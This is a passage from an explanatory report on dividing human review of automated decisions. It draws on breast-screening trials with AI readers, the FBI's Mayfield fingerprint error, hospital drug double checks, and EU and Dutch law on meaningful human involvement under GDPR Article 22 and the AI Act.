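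These reasons apply less well to the final assessor. She receives a file that two colleagues have already approved, much like the circuit boards that arrived with the robot's marks. If their work is usually good, she will learn to trust it. The input assessor can still assume that someone further along will notice anything serious. Separate tasks allow a missed error to be traced to one person, but this will motivate her only if she expects someone to trace it. In the chemical plant experiments, the expectation of individual feedback made the difference.

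Loafing can also do more damage in staged review, because nobody else does the same checks. In the benefits office example, the input assessor caught 120 of the 200 input errors, and the final assessor caught 16 of the remaining 80. If the input assessor's catch rate halves, she catches 60, and the final assessor catches 28 of the remaining 140. The total falls from 136 to 88, because the final assessor makes up for only 12 of the 60 errors the input assessor no longer catches.

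None of these experiments tests staged review. The cockpit study comes closest, since the pilot and co-pilot had different duties, but both were supposed to watch the same instruments. In the Berlin experiments, partners duplicated each other's monitoring, and Chiang and colleagues gave every member of a group the same facts. Assessors would probably loaf less if each had their own task, but for now this is an inference from what makes people loaf in other settings.

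Researchers could test this fairly easily by planting errors in the inputs, sub-decisions and final outputs of a set of invented claims. They could give the same claims to three people under staged review, three under duplicate review, and one person with as much working time as a whole team. Half the participants in each arrangement would expect individual feedback. If the staged teams did well even without feedback, a separate task would be enough to keep people careful. If they did well only with feedback, an office would need to check its assessors' individual work under either design.

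## What has divided checking achieved in hospitals and fingerprint laboratories?

Hospitals and fingerprint laboratories relied on second checkers long before AI. Two specialists read the same mammogram, a second fingerprint examiner verifies a match, and a second nurse checks a dangerous drug. These forms of duplicate review show what a second check adds when the checkers are experts and a mistake can lead to someone's death or imprisonment.

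### Two readers for every mammogram

In the breast screening programme of the UK's National Health Service (NHS), two specialists separately examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. This is called *double reading*. The second specialist may or may not know the first one's decision, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*. Double reading therefore includes both independent checks and checks that the first decision could influence.

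When the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* describes what happens when they agree. If both would recall the woman, some centres recall her at once and others arbitrate first. If neither would, nothing further happens. Arbitration can therefore remove false alarms, but it cannot find a cancer that both readers missed.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Pairs of specialists arbitrated the cases again for the study. If one reader's suspicion had been enough for a recall, the centres would have recalled 8.7 per cent of the women without cancer. Arbitration reduced this to 3.5 per cent, which would have spared about 2,300 women an unnecessary recall. But the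 arbiters dismissed about 56 of the 403 cancers that at least one reader had flagged.

That is about 40 false alarms avoided for each cancer dismissed. The researchers counted every cancer that doctors diagnosed in the women during 39 months of follow-up, so some of those dismissed were hard to see.

### Letting an AI decide who gets two readers

Double reading takes up a lot of specialists' time, and the UK has 30 per cent fewer radiologists than it needs. Hospitals could save time by keeping the second reader only for the mammograms most likely to show cancer.

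The Swedish MASAI trial tested this by randomly assigning 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. One radiologist read examinations that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of examinations went to a single reader. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

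*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that the AI-supported group in a screening trial had 44.2 per cent less screen-reading work and no significant increase in false positives. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026, adding the number of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives the sensitivity and specificity.

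| MASAI result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that interval cancers did not rise by more than 20 per cent (the margin reported in The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening*). The rate was 12 per cent lower, but this could be due to chance.

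The AI-supported group had about 75 more cancers found at screening and about 11 fewer interval cancers. So most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found within two years without AI support. Some may never have caused harm, but in the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers a real benefit more likely because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

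The trial removed a human reader from most examinations and gave the remaining readers an AI, so it compares one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists. It doesn't show that the second reader was superfluous, and a hospital that dropped the second reader without adding the AI could not expect the same results.

The rule also depends on how well the AI sorts the examinations. In Norwegian screening data, the software version used in MASAI gave 87.1 per cent of the cancers found by screening a score of 10. The rest, about one in eight, would have had only one reader under MASAI's rule. More than half of the interval cancers, where a second reader would be most useful, would also have had only one. A newer version gave that score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found by screening but did no better on interval cancers.

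MASAI still uses duplicate review, but only for high-risk cases. A benefits office could do the same by sending only claims with high risk scores to two assessors, though both would then know that the claim had scored high.

### An AI that reads in the background

Another option is to keep both human readers and hide the AI's result until they have finished. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tried this in routine screening around Aberdeen. Two people read each mammogram as usual, and arbitration settled their disagreements. Staff saw the AI's result and looked again only when the AI had flagged possible cancer and the human process had cleared the woman.

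Routine screening of 10,889 women found 106 cancers. The AI's flags led to 1,345 further reviews and 55 recalls, which found 11 more cancers, an increase of about 10 per cent. Human arbiters had already considered four of those 11 women and decided not to recall them.

Finding each additional cancer took about 122 reviews, 63 per cent of which lasted no more than half a minute. The reviewers could often dismiss a mark the AI had flagged because an older mammogram showed it too. Another 44 women had further tests and turned out not to have cancer. Because the three-year follow-up isn't finished, nobody yet knows how many cancers the reviewers dismissed.

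This is good evidence for keeping a check independent until the end. The radiologists could not rely on the AI, and the AI had no access to their opinion, so it could detect cancers that two people and sometimes an arbiter had missed. The study did not compare the AI with a third human reader, who might have found some of the same cancers at greater expense.

De Vries and colleagues also simulated ways to save work. In their main version, there is no second human read when neither the first reader nor the AI flags a case for recall, and the additional reviews remain. This would cut human reads by 31 per cent if one person arbitrated, or by 19 per cent if three did. The simulation assumes that first readers would work exactly as they did when they knew a colleague would read after them. The experiments on social loafing give a reason to doubt that, though it isn't obvious whether a reader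 would take more care without a colleague or less care with an AI.

### When the AI is right and the arbiters overrule it

Warren and colleagues tested a bigger change, in which a Google AI replaced the second reader. Their team included Google employees. They kept the first reader's original decision, added the AI's, and sent cases to arbitration under each centre's normal rules.

The overall result was about as good as with two humans. After arbitration, one human and the AI found 49.2 per cent of cancers and correctly cleared 96.8 per cent of healthy women, compared with 48.0 and 96.5 per cent for two humans. The detection rates look low because of the long follow-up. The number of human reads halved, or fell by 46 per cent after allowing for mammograms that the AI could not process. But arbitrations rose by 53 per cent, and more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements.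 If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read, total reading time fell by about 40 per cent.

Before arbitration, the AI flagged many cancers that the original screening had missed, which seemed more valuable than saving time. The table shows what happened to the 371 cancers that doctors diagnosed before or at the next screening. Its figures are calculated from the percentages that Warren and colleagues report.

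| Cancers that screening originally missed | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one reader | 51 | 124 |
| Still recalled after arbitration | 21 | 31 |

Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage. Across all types of cancer, the arbiters overruled the AI's correct decisions to recall 93 women. The original screening had found cancer in 13 of them. The other 80 had cancers that were detected later, so earlier treatment might have been possible.

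The arbiters had some good reasons for rejecting the AI's findings. Researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbiter who saw healthy tissue there was right to doubt the AI. In another 20 cases, the AI had marked the cancer but also other areas. The arbiters also rejected the AI's finding in 24 cases where it had marked only the cancer.

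The arbiters could compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which the AI could not do, and may have dismissed a suspicious area because it had not changed. The AI gave no reasons for what it flagged and no measure of its confidence. In a later survey, 15 of the 21 arbiters who responded said they only "somewhat trusted" it.

The arbiters also saw many false alarms, as 8,148 of the 8,732 cases they judged involved women without cancer. In 3,124 of these cases the AI had recommended recall, and the arbiters correctly overruled it in 2,307, or 74 per cent. By comparison, the assumption that the invented arbiter in the benefits office judges 90 per cent of stopped cases correctly looks too high.

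The arbiters knew which opinion came from the AI, and many were too ready to reject it, which is the opposite of automation bias. However, one of the centres also sends cases to arbitration when both readers want a recall, so in some of the 93 cases the arbiters may have overruled a human colleague as well as the AI, rather than choosing between them.

A smaller experiment points in a similar direction. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist made the final decision after either an AI or another radiologist had read the mammogram. The AI caught 83.6 per cent of cancers and the human first readers caught 84.3 per cent, but the radiologists making the final decision caught 85.2 per cent after an AI's reading and 90.7 per cent after a human's. After an AI's reading, they either dismissed more correct alarms or were worse at finding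 the cancers the first reader had missed. The AI also raised many more false alarms than the human first readers, which may have made its correct alarms less convincing.

Replacing one of two checkers with software can therefore save time without making the results worse. Whether it also catches more errors depends on the person who settles the disagreements, and that person needs to see why the software's result differs from the remaining checker's.

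### The fingerprint that four experts got wrong

Fingerprint examiners also duplicate each other's work. At the FBI, a second examiner must verify every identification, but in 2004 the bureau still linked an innocent man to a terrorist attack. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published a detailed reconstruction of the error in 2006.

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI through Interpol. Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint units, marked some of the print's features, such as points where a ridge ends or splits. On 15 March he searched databases that held the prints of more than 47 million people. The computer returned lists of up to 20 candidates, ranked by similarity.

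The next day, Green began comparing the candidates with the print from the bag. The fourth on one list looked like a match. He asked his unit chief, Michael Wieners, to view the two images side by side, and Wieners said the comparison looked good. Green decided he had found the source and, following normal practice, stopped comparing the other candidates on that list. He looked up the name only after making this decision. It was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file because of an arrest as a teenager.

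Several other people then looked at the match:

| Person | Role | Knew of the identification? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Massey | Official verifier, with 35 years' experience | Yes | Agreed |
| Michael Wieners | Unit chief, reviewed the result | Yes | Agreed |
| Two other examiners | Informal look | At least one did | Noticed differences but did not finish |
| Another unit chief | Checked the report's form and contents | Yes | Did not re-examine the match |
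| Kenneth Moses | Independent expert appointed by the court | Yes | Agreed |

The upper left part of the print didn't match Mayfield's finger at all, and Wieners later said that it had given him "heartburn from the get-go". He accepted Green's explanation that this part came from a separate touch, perhaps by somebody else. The two examiners who took an informal look were also troubled by differences, but neither had the job of objecting. One found the comparison too difficult for the time he had, and the other handed the prints back for lack of time.

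On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later, the FBI's examiners said they were absolutely confident, though they had not found out why the Spanish disagreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, Moses confirmed the identification in court, and the Spanish police announced the same day that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

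Several people took part in the process, but almost everyone who judged the match compared the same print with the same candidate, and the others did not have to reach a conclusion. Nobody was separately assigned to check whether the print from the bag was clear enough to support the details that Green relied on.

### Why the checkers repeated the error

Part of the explanation is that ten features of the print from the bag fitted both Mayfield and Daoud in position and in the number of ridges between them. Such a coincidence is extremely rare between two people chosen at random, but the computer had searched a huge database for the closest resemblance. Daoud was not in it, so the closest match it found was a stranger with a confusingly similar print. Ken Smith, an examiner who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about wrong identifications, recalled 25 to 30 of them,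 all but one of which had started with a computer search.

The examiners' errors therefore had a common cause, since all of them faced the same deceptive evidence.

After seeing Mayfield's print, the examiners then began to find matching details in blurred parts of the print from the bag. The Office of the Inspector General identified five such features that had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. None of the five was among the seven that Green had marked before the search. The Office calls this *circular reasoning*, because the examiners let the suspect's print guide what they saw in the evidence, then used what they saw to identify the suspect.

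It is less certain how much knowing Green's conclusion swayed the later checkers. An international panel of fingerprint experts, which the FBI called in soon after the error, thought that this knowledge had "tainted" the later examinations. The Inspector General's office did not find enough evidence for that. Massey declined an interview and had not been required to write down how he reached his conclusion, but colleagues described him as meticulous and unlikely to defer to anyone. The investigators also considered it significant that Moses made the same mistake, although he had no FBI colleagues to please.

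Moses's mistake is weaker evidence than it seems, because he knew his colleagues' answer even though he was free from pressure by them. In his account of the error, he described the moment his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". We therefore can't use his case to separate the effect of a misleading print from the effect of knowing what others had concluded. Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review.

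Verifiers rarely disagreed with the first examiners. Wieners had not had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since he became unit chief in 2001, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications. This could mean that first examiners were careful because they knew someone would check their work, or that the checks caught very little. Agreeing was easier, because a verifier who disagreed had to expect a supervisor to decide which of two colleagues had made an error.

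The FBI later reviewed other cases in which a database search had led to the identification of a single print. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the review found no false identifications. Mayfield's case was therefore exceptional, and it is better evidence of how checks can fail together than of how often they do.

### Controlling what each examiner sees

Blind verification hides the first examiner's conclusion from the second. This is hard to do if a laboratory sends only matches for verification, because the second examiner then knows that the first found a match. The Inspector General's office therefore recommended adding decoys, pairs of prints from different people, to a small percentage of verifications, so that the verifier would have to consider that nobody might have identified the print. The first examiner should have no part in choosing the decoys.

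By 2011, the FBI had made blind verification mandatory in certain cases, the Office of the Inspector General reported in a follow-up review. These cases include those that rest on a single print, as Mayfield's did, according to Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*.

Blind verification stops one examiner from influencing another, but it cannot make misleading evidence clearer. A blind verifier in 2004 would not have known that Green had found a match, and might have taken the upper left part of the print more seriously. She would still have seen the same ten similar features.

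*Linear sequential unmasking*, which the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, is a separate method that deals with the circular reasoning. An examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before she sees the suspect's print. She may revise her notes afterwards, within limits, but must record each change. She is not shown information about the case that she doesn't need for the comparison, such as a confession or a suspect's religion.

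In the Mayfield case, this would have left a written record of what Green saw before he opened Mayfield's file. The five doubtful features would have appeared as later additions, and a verifier could have asked why Green noticed them only after opening the file. The FBI has adopted part of this idea by requiring examiners to document their analysis of a print separately from the comparison.

The sequence resembles staged review because an examiner studies the evidence separately before the computer's candidate can influence that examination. It isn't a team design in itself, since one examiner can carry out both stages, but a laboratory could also have one person record the features and a colleague compare them.

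Tests of examiners suggest that independent duplication can work well for ordinary errors. In a 2011 experiment by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints. They wrongly matched prints from different people in 0.1 per cent of comparisons and wrongly excluded prints from the same person in 7.5 per cent. No two examiners made a false match on the same pair, so a second, independent examiner would have caught all the false matches, as well as most of the wrong exclusions. However, there were very few false matches, and the examiners knew they were being tested. Blind verification can catch errors in this way when examiners make different mistakes, but in Mayfield's case they made the same one.

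### Double checks on hospital wards

Nurses often have to find a colleague to check a high-risk drug before they give it, and how they do this varies a great deal. Suppose a child needs 10 milligrams of a drug that contains 10 milligrams per millilitre. The right dose is 1 millilitre, but the nurse miscalculates and draws up 10 millilitres. In an *independent* double check, her colleague reads the prescription, works out the dose alone and compares the answers. When two nurses check *together*, the first may hold up the syringe and say, "Ten millilitres, is that right?", so her colleague hears the wrong answer before doing the sum.

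Both are duplicate review, but only the independent check produces a second answer that can disagree with the first. The non-independent check is closer to Massey's position in the Mayfield case.

Double checks are a common rule in hospitals, but a 2020 review by Alain Koyama and colleagues found too little good evidence to say whether two nurses make fewer errors than one. Part of the difficulty is that hospitals record that a check took place, usually as two signatures, but not how the nurses did it.

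In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues avoided this problem by watching 298 nurses give more than 5,000 doses in an Australian children's hospital. The nurses double-checked nearly all the doses for which the hospital required it, but very rarely did so independently. The required checks had no clear association with fewer errors. This is important evidence about what a double-check rule produces on a busy ward, but poor evidence against independent checking, since there was hardly any to observe.

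Hospitals also have something closer to staged review. A doctor prescribes the drug, a pharmacist may check the prescription against the patient's other medicines, and a nurse confirms the patient's identity at the bedside. Because they see different things, the pharmacist can notice a dangerous combination of drugs and the nurse can notice the wrong wristband. The bedside studies only compare one nurse with two at the last step, so a hospital can't use them to judge whether a second nurse adds more than a pharmacist would.

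In the Australian study, doses that nurses double-checked by choice did have fewer errors. This may be because careful nurses both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes. But a colleague probably also pays more attention when a nurse asks for help because a dose looks odd than when the nurse just needs a second signature.

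## When does the law count divided review as real human involvement?

In the EU, a decision about a person can be unlawful simply because no human really took part in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a general ban that applies even if nobody complains.

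The ban on solely automated decisions has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law allows it and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Otherwise it needs meaningful human intervention to keep the decision outside the ban.

This gives organisations a reason to exaggerate how much their staff do. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out a further incentive. An organisation that puts a person in the process may argue that it no longer has to tell people about the automation, and people who don't know about an algorithm cannot easily complain that nobody checked it.

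### What the reviewer must be able to do

The GDPR does not define meaningful intervention. The main test comes from guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities, which require human oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the algorithm's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

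The relevant data can go beyond what the algorithm used. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens made this point in its March 2025 draft and warned that a decision may still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to judge which facts matter. Review by an assessor who can see only the score and an "approve" button would probably fail this test, however experienced she is.

Levitina thinks the law requires too little of reviewers. Organisations have to ensure that human intervention is meaningful, but the GDPR sets no standards for the quality of the reviewers' work. She wants organisations to assess their reviewers as part of the impact assessment they already have to carry out for automated decisions.

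### Can several partial checks add up?

The guidelines describe one reviewer who has everything she needs. In staged review, the three assessors in the benefits office have different parts of it:

| Assessor | What she sees | What she can change |
|---|---|---|
| A | The form and a payslip, but no score | The inputs |
| B | The income estimate, address match and fraud-risk score | The sub-decisions |
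| C | The proposed outcome and her colleagues' notes | The outcome |

The wording of Article 22 gives some support for counting the reviewers' work together. It concerns what a decision is based on and doesn't require all the human judgement to come from one person. If A corrects the mother's income and B removes the 40 points for her blank address, people have clearly influenced the result before C sees it. Levitina similarly argues for treating the human and automated steps as one compound process. The draft Dutch guidance goes furthest, presenting a team that checks at several points as one way to arrange meaningful intervention.

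The argument against is that none of the three passes the test alone. A has the original documents but no authority over the outcome, and C has that authority but may never see the documents. If the payslip and the lease are each correct but don't fit together, all three can do their jobs properly without anyone considering all the relevant data.

The timing of A's check is also a problem. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the Dutch government on Article 22, places the human between the automated decision and its consequences. The authority accepts that a decision is not fully automated if meaningful intervention came earlier, but it expects the person who intervenes to be able to judge whether the algorithm was right to select this case, and to know how the algorithm influences the outcome. A can't judge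 the algorithm's score in this case because A's check happens before the score exists.

The objection is much weaker if C can open the whole file, understands what the software did and can send a case back. She then meets the test herself, and the other two help her do it well. If C sees only a summary, the office has to argue that three incomplete reviews make a complete one, which is risky without a court ruling to support it. A design that catches many errors can therefore still be legally weak if nobody in it sees the whole case.

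### When the score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, often called the SCHUFA judgment, makes it harder to rely on a human check at the end. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman the court calls OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her only her score and, in broad terms, how it calculated scores. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

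The Court asked whether three conditions were met: that there was a decision, that it was based solely on automated processing, and that it had legal or similarly significant effects. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated score. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. So if a bank "draws strongly" on the score, calculating it is itself an automated decision, which Article 22 bans unless an exception applies.

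The Court also wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had calculated the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know.

At the benefits office, then, C's signature does not necessarily make a refusal a human decision. If she refuses almost everyone with a high fraud-risk score, the score may already count as the decision by the time the file reaches her. The Dutch Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025), a letter from the junior justice minister to parliament, likewise concludes that human involvement isn't enough if the decision depends mainly on the score.

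The Court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the Court's conclusion rested on a finding of fact about how banks used the scores. If the software flags 2,000 claims and C refuses 1,950 of them, the office is in much the same position as the banks. It has a better case if she refuses only 900. But a high refusal rate, like a low override rate, doesn't prove too much reliance on its own, since the score may be accurate. The judgment would pose little risk to the caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, whose decisions showed no association with the scores.

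The judgment may make B's check more valuable. If she examines the risk score and can correct it before anyone acts on it, the office can argue that the score C receives is no longer the product of software alone. This is an inference, because the Court didn't consider such an arrangement. The argument also doesn't help when the score is opaque and B can't correct it.

It is also uncertain how far the judgment applies to scores that an organisation calculates for itself. The Court reasoned in part that the bank lacked the information needed to explain the score. That argument is weaker for an office that runs its own software, because the office can't claim to lack this information. But the Court's broad definition of a decision doesn't depend on who owns the software.

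### Decisions made in stages

Two years before SCHUFA, Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examined how Article 22 applies when a process has both automated and manual stages. They identified five complications, each of which can arise in staged review.

People may review most cases properly while the software decides some alone. Suppose assessors read every claim except those with the highest scores, which the software refuses at once. The office could truthfully report that people review 95 per cent of claims, but the software would still refuse the other 5 per cent without human involvement.

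It can be unclear which step is the decision. For the mother's claim, it could be the fraud-risk score, the proposal to investigate, or C's signature. The SCHUFA judgment has since partly resolved this by holding that an early step can count as a decision if later steps rely strongly on it.

It is also unclear whether an effect has to occur or only be possible. If C clears the mother after a short check, she may never notice that the software flagged her, while the next claimant loses her benefit. In the view of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the test is whether this *type* of decision could affect people significantly. On that view, an office can't defend its process by pointing to the people it didn't harm.

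An automated step can also decide cases before any human sees them. If software rejects 900 of 1,000 job applicants, careful interviews with the other 100 make no difference to the 900. Similarly, if a benefits office's software sends claims it classifies as safe straight to payment, no assessor sees the claim of someone who is underpaid.

Focusing on the final step can also lead an office to overlook the earlier ones. An office that trains C thoroughly and gives her plenty of time may still have an unlawful process because of an earlier filter that nobody thought of as a decision. One good check at the end may therefore not cover every decision in the process. This is a legal argument for checking at several points, though it doesn't show that partial checks together count as real human involvement.

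### Two reviewers at Uber

Dutch courts have considered duplicate review in a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, Uber used software to detect potentially fraudulent behaviour and deactivated a driver only after two employees of its risk team had both agreed to do so. The court in Amsterdam accepted in 2021 that this was enough human involvement.

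The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It rejected Uber's defence that a human was in the loop and found that, on the facts, the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the drivers lost a significant part of their income and that there was no personal contact with them. A reviewer who never speaks to a driver has only the company's data, so she is unlikely to learn of an innocent explanation for a suspicious pattern.

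The consequences were serious enough for Article 22 to apply. For the Uber case and a parallel one against Ola, another taxi platform, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens mentions the loss of work and income, and accusations that could lead to a report to the regulator or the loss of a taxi licence. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) notes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about how the algorithms worked.

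Under Uber's rule, either employee could prevent a deactivation by disagreeing, so a wrong accusation had to get past both of them. But a second reviewer adds no protection if neither reviewer really examines the case. Duplicate review may still satisfy Article 22 after the ruling, though an organisation has to show what its reviewers did and can't rely on how many of them agreed.

### How the Dutch apply this to selecting cases

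Most Dutch tools only select cases for a closer look, so whether Article 22 covers them depends largely on what happens to the person as a result. In the SyRI case, which concerned a system that linked government data to find people at risk of committing fraud, a court in The Hague agreed that submitting a risk report about someone had a significant effect. But the court did not decide whether this was automated decision-making, as *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains.

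In 2024, the government's lawyers thought automated risk selection probably could fall under Article 22. The finance ministry then asked the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens for advice about tax returns. The tax administration's software applies selection rules to every return. Some rules rest on general assumptions, for example that people who have just bought their first home often make mistakes. The software accepts most returns as filed and picks out others for an official to check.

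The authority regards each selection as a decision based on *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. This is true even of the returns that the software does not pick out, because it has profiled those taxpayers as low-risk. The legal outcome depends on what follows:

| What happens to the tax return | The authority's view |
|---|---|
| The software accepts it and issues the tax assessment | Fully automated, but Dutch law allows it because the amount follows from the return and not from the profile |
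| An official checks it and then sets the amount | Not solely automated, provided the official knows how the selection rule works |
| The selection itself has other serious consequences | Banned without a specific law if no person intervenes first |

In the second case, the official has to find out whether the assumption behind the rule is true of this taxpayer. If the software selected a return because the taxpayer is a first-time buyer, the official has to check whether this buyer made a mistake. Going through the return again isn't enough if she doesn't know why she received it.

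In the authority's view, ordinary questions and a delay do not affect a taxpayer significantly. Being selected year after year because of one earlier selection could, as could automatically sharing the "risk" label with other agencies. An unannounced home visit that the computer alone decided on would also be unlawful without a specific law. A final assessor cannot prevent consequences that occur before she sees the file.

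The authority therefore allows public bodies to use risk selection without a specific law only on five conditions. They must look for discrimination beforehand and address it, keep checking for it afterwards, and attach consequences to a selection only after meaningful human intervention. The selection must have no other significant automatic effects, and people must be able to find out about it.

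A member of parliament asked whether this was more lenient than the SCHUFA judgment. The Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid replied that it was not, because the authority also requires the human intervention to be meaningful. The two positions are compatible as long as the selection leads only to a check. Lenders almost always refused applicants with a low credit score, whereas an official who checks a selected tax return can still find nothing wrong with it. If officials corrected nearly every selected return without much thought, the difference would largely disappear.

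The tax administration may have trouble meeting these conditions. In its August 2025 letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted that the selection criteria for more than half of the tools rested on general experience or had no documented basis. It asked for a plan to test all the tools against the legal requirements by 1 December 2025. The missing documentation is also a problem for the reviewers, since an official can't check whether an assumption is true of a taxpayer if nobody recorded it.

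*Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, an interior ministry-funded survey of public service bodies, found a similar weakness. The eleven bodies interviewed gave the impression that the ban did not apply to their tools. Many said that selection had no effect on how staff then treated a file. The researchers did not test this claim, and some of the bodies were still working out which tools they used. The experiments on anchoring give reason to doubt the claim. It is also hard to reconcile with the authority's advice, because staff who treat a selected file like any other are not checking whether the software had a good reason to select it.

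### Where the law requires two people

The EU's AI Act contains a rare explicit requirement for a second reviewer. Article 14(5) covers *remote biometric identification*, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database of suspects. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This is duplicate review in which both people have to agree, and it guards mainly against false matches. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches and correctly confirms 90 per cent of true ones. If they judge independently, they will both confirm only 4 per cent of false matches, but also only 81 per cent of true ones. That is probably a sensible trade-off for a system that can lead to an arrest.

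The Act doesn't say how separate the two checks have to be. One of the reviewers may be the person who operates the system, and an automatic record of both checks can be enough. The rule doesn't expressly forbid the second reviewer from learning the first one's answer. The FBI's experts in the Mayfield case could easily have met such a requirement. EU or national law can also set the two-person rule aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are the fields where such systems are most likely to be used.

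For other high-risk systems, including AI that public bodies use to assess who is entitled to benefits, Article 26(2) only requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't specify how many people are needed or which stages they should check. The Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so many of the simple Dutch decision trees probably fall outside it.

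Neither rule applies yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and complying with the AI Act does not exempt an organisation from it.

### Britain's new rule and a proposed change to Article 22

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

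The answer matters less under the Act than in the EU, because the Act generally permits automated decisions and keeps strict limits mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as health data. But if a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The phrase "in the taking of the decision" seems to fit C's work better than A's. An office could argue that A's corrections are part of taking the decision, but the wording doesn't settle the point.

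The EU's 2026 amendment changed the AI Act but not Article 22. A separate European Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword Article 22 as a list of situations in which organisations may make decisions automatically. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That would give lenders, for example, less reason to employ reviewers purely for legal protection. The proposal keeps the words "based solely on automated processing", so the benefits office would still have to show that its assessors have a real part in its decisions.

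## What must an organisation arrange for divided review to work?

The law says little about how assessors should work together. Even if an office puts three people on the mother's claim, A may have no time to open payslips, B may be unable to change what she finds, and C may assume the other two have settled everything.

Morgan and colleagues suggest a way of looking for such gaps. They borrow it from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people organise shared activities. Ostrom was interested in *rules in use*, the dos and don'ts that people learn on the job and that may not appear in any document. She sorted them into seven kinds:

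| Kind of rule | What it settles | Example from a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles there are | Junior doctor, consultant |
| Boundary | Who may enter or leave a role | A doctor needs a licence |
| Choice | What each person may do | Some decisions need a consultant |
| Scope | Which outcomes are possible | National guidance limits the treatments on offer |
| Information | What each person knows | Doctors hand over patients to the next shift |
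| Aggregation | How separate judgements become one decision | A team meeting agrees on a treatment plan |
| Payoff | What people gain or lose by their actions | Seniors' assessments affect a junior's career |

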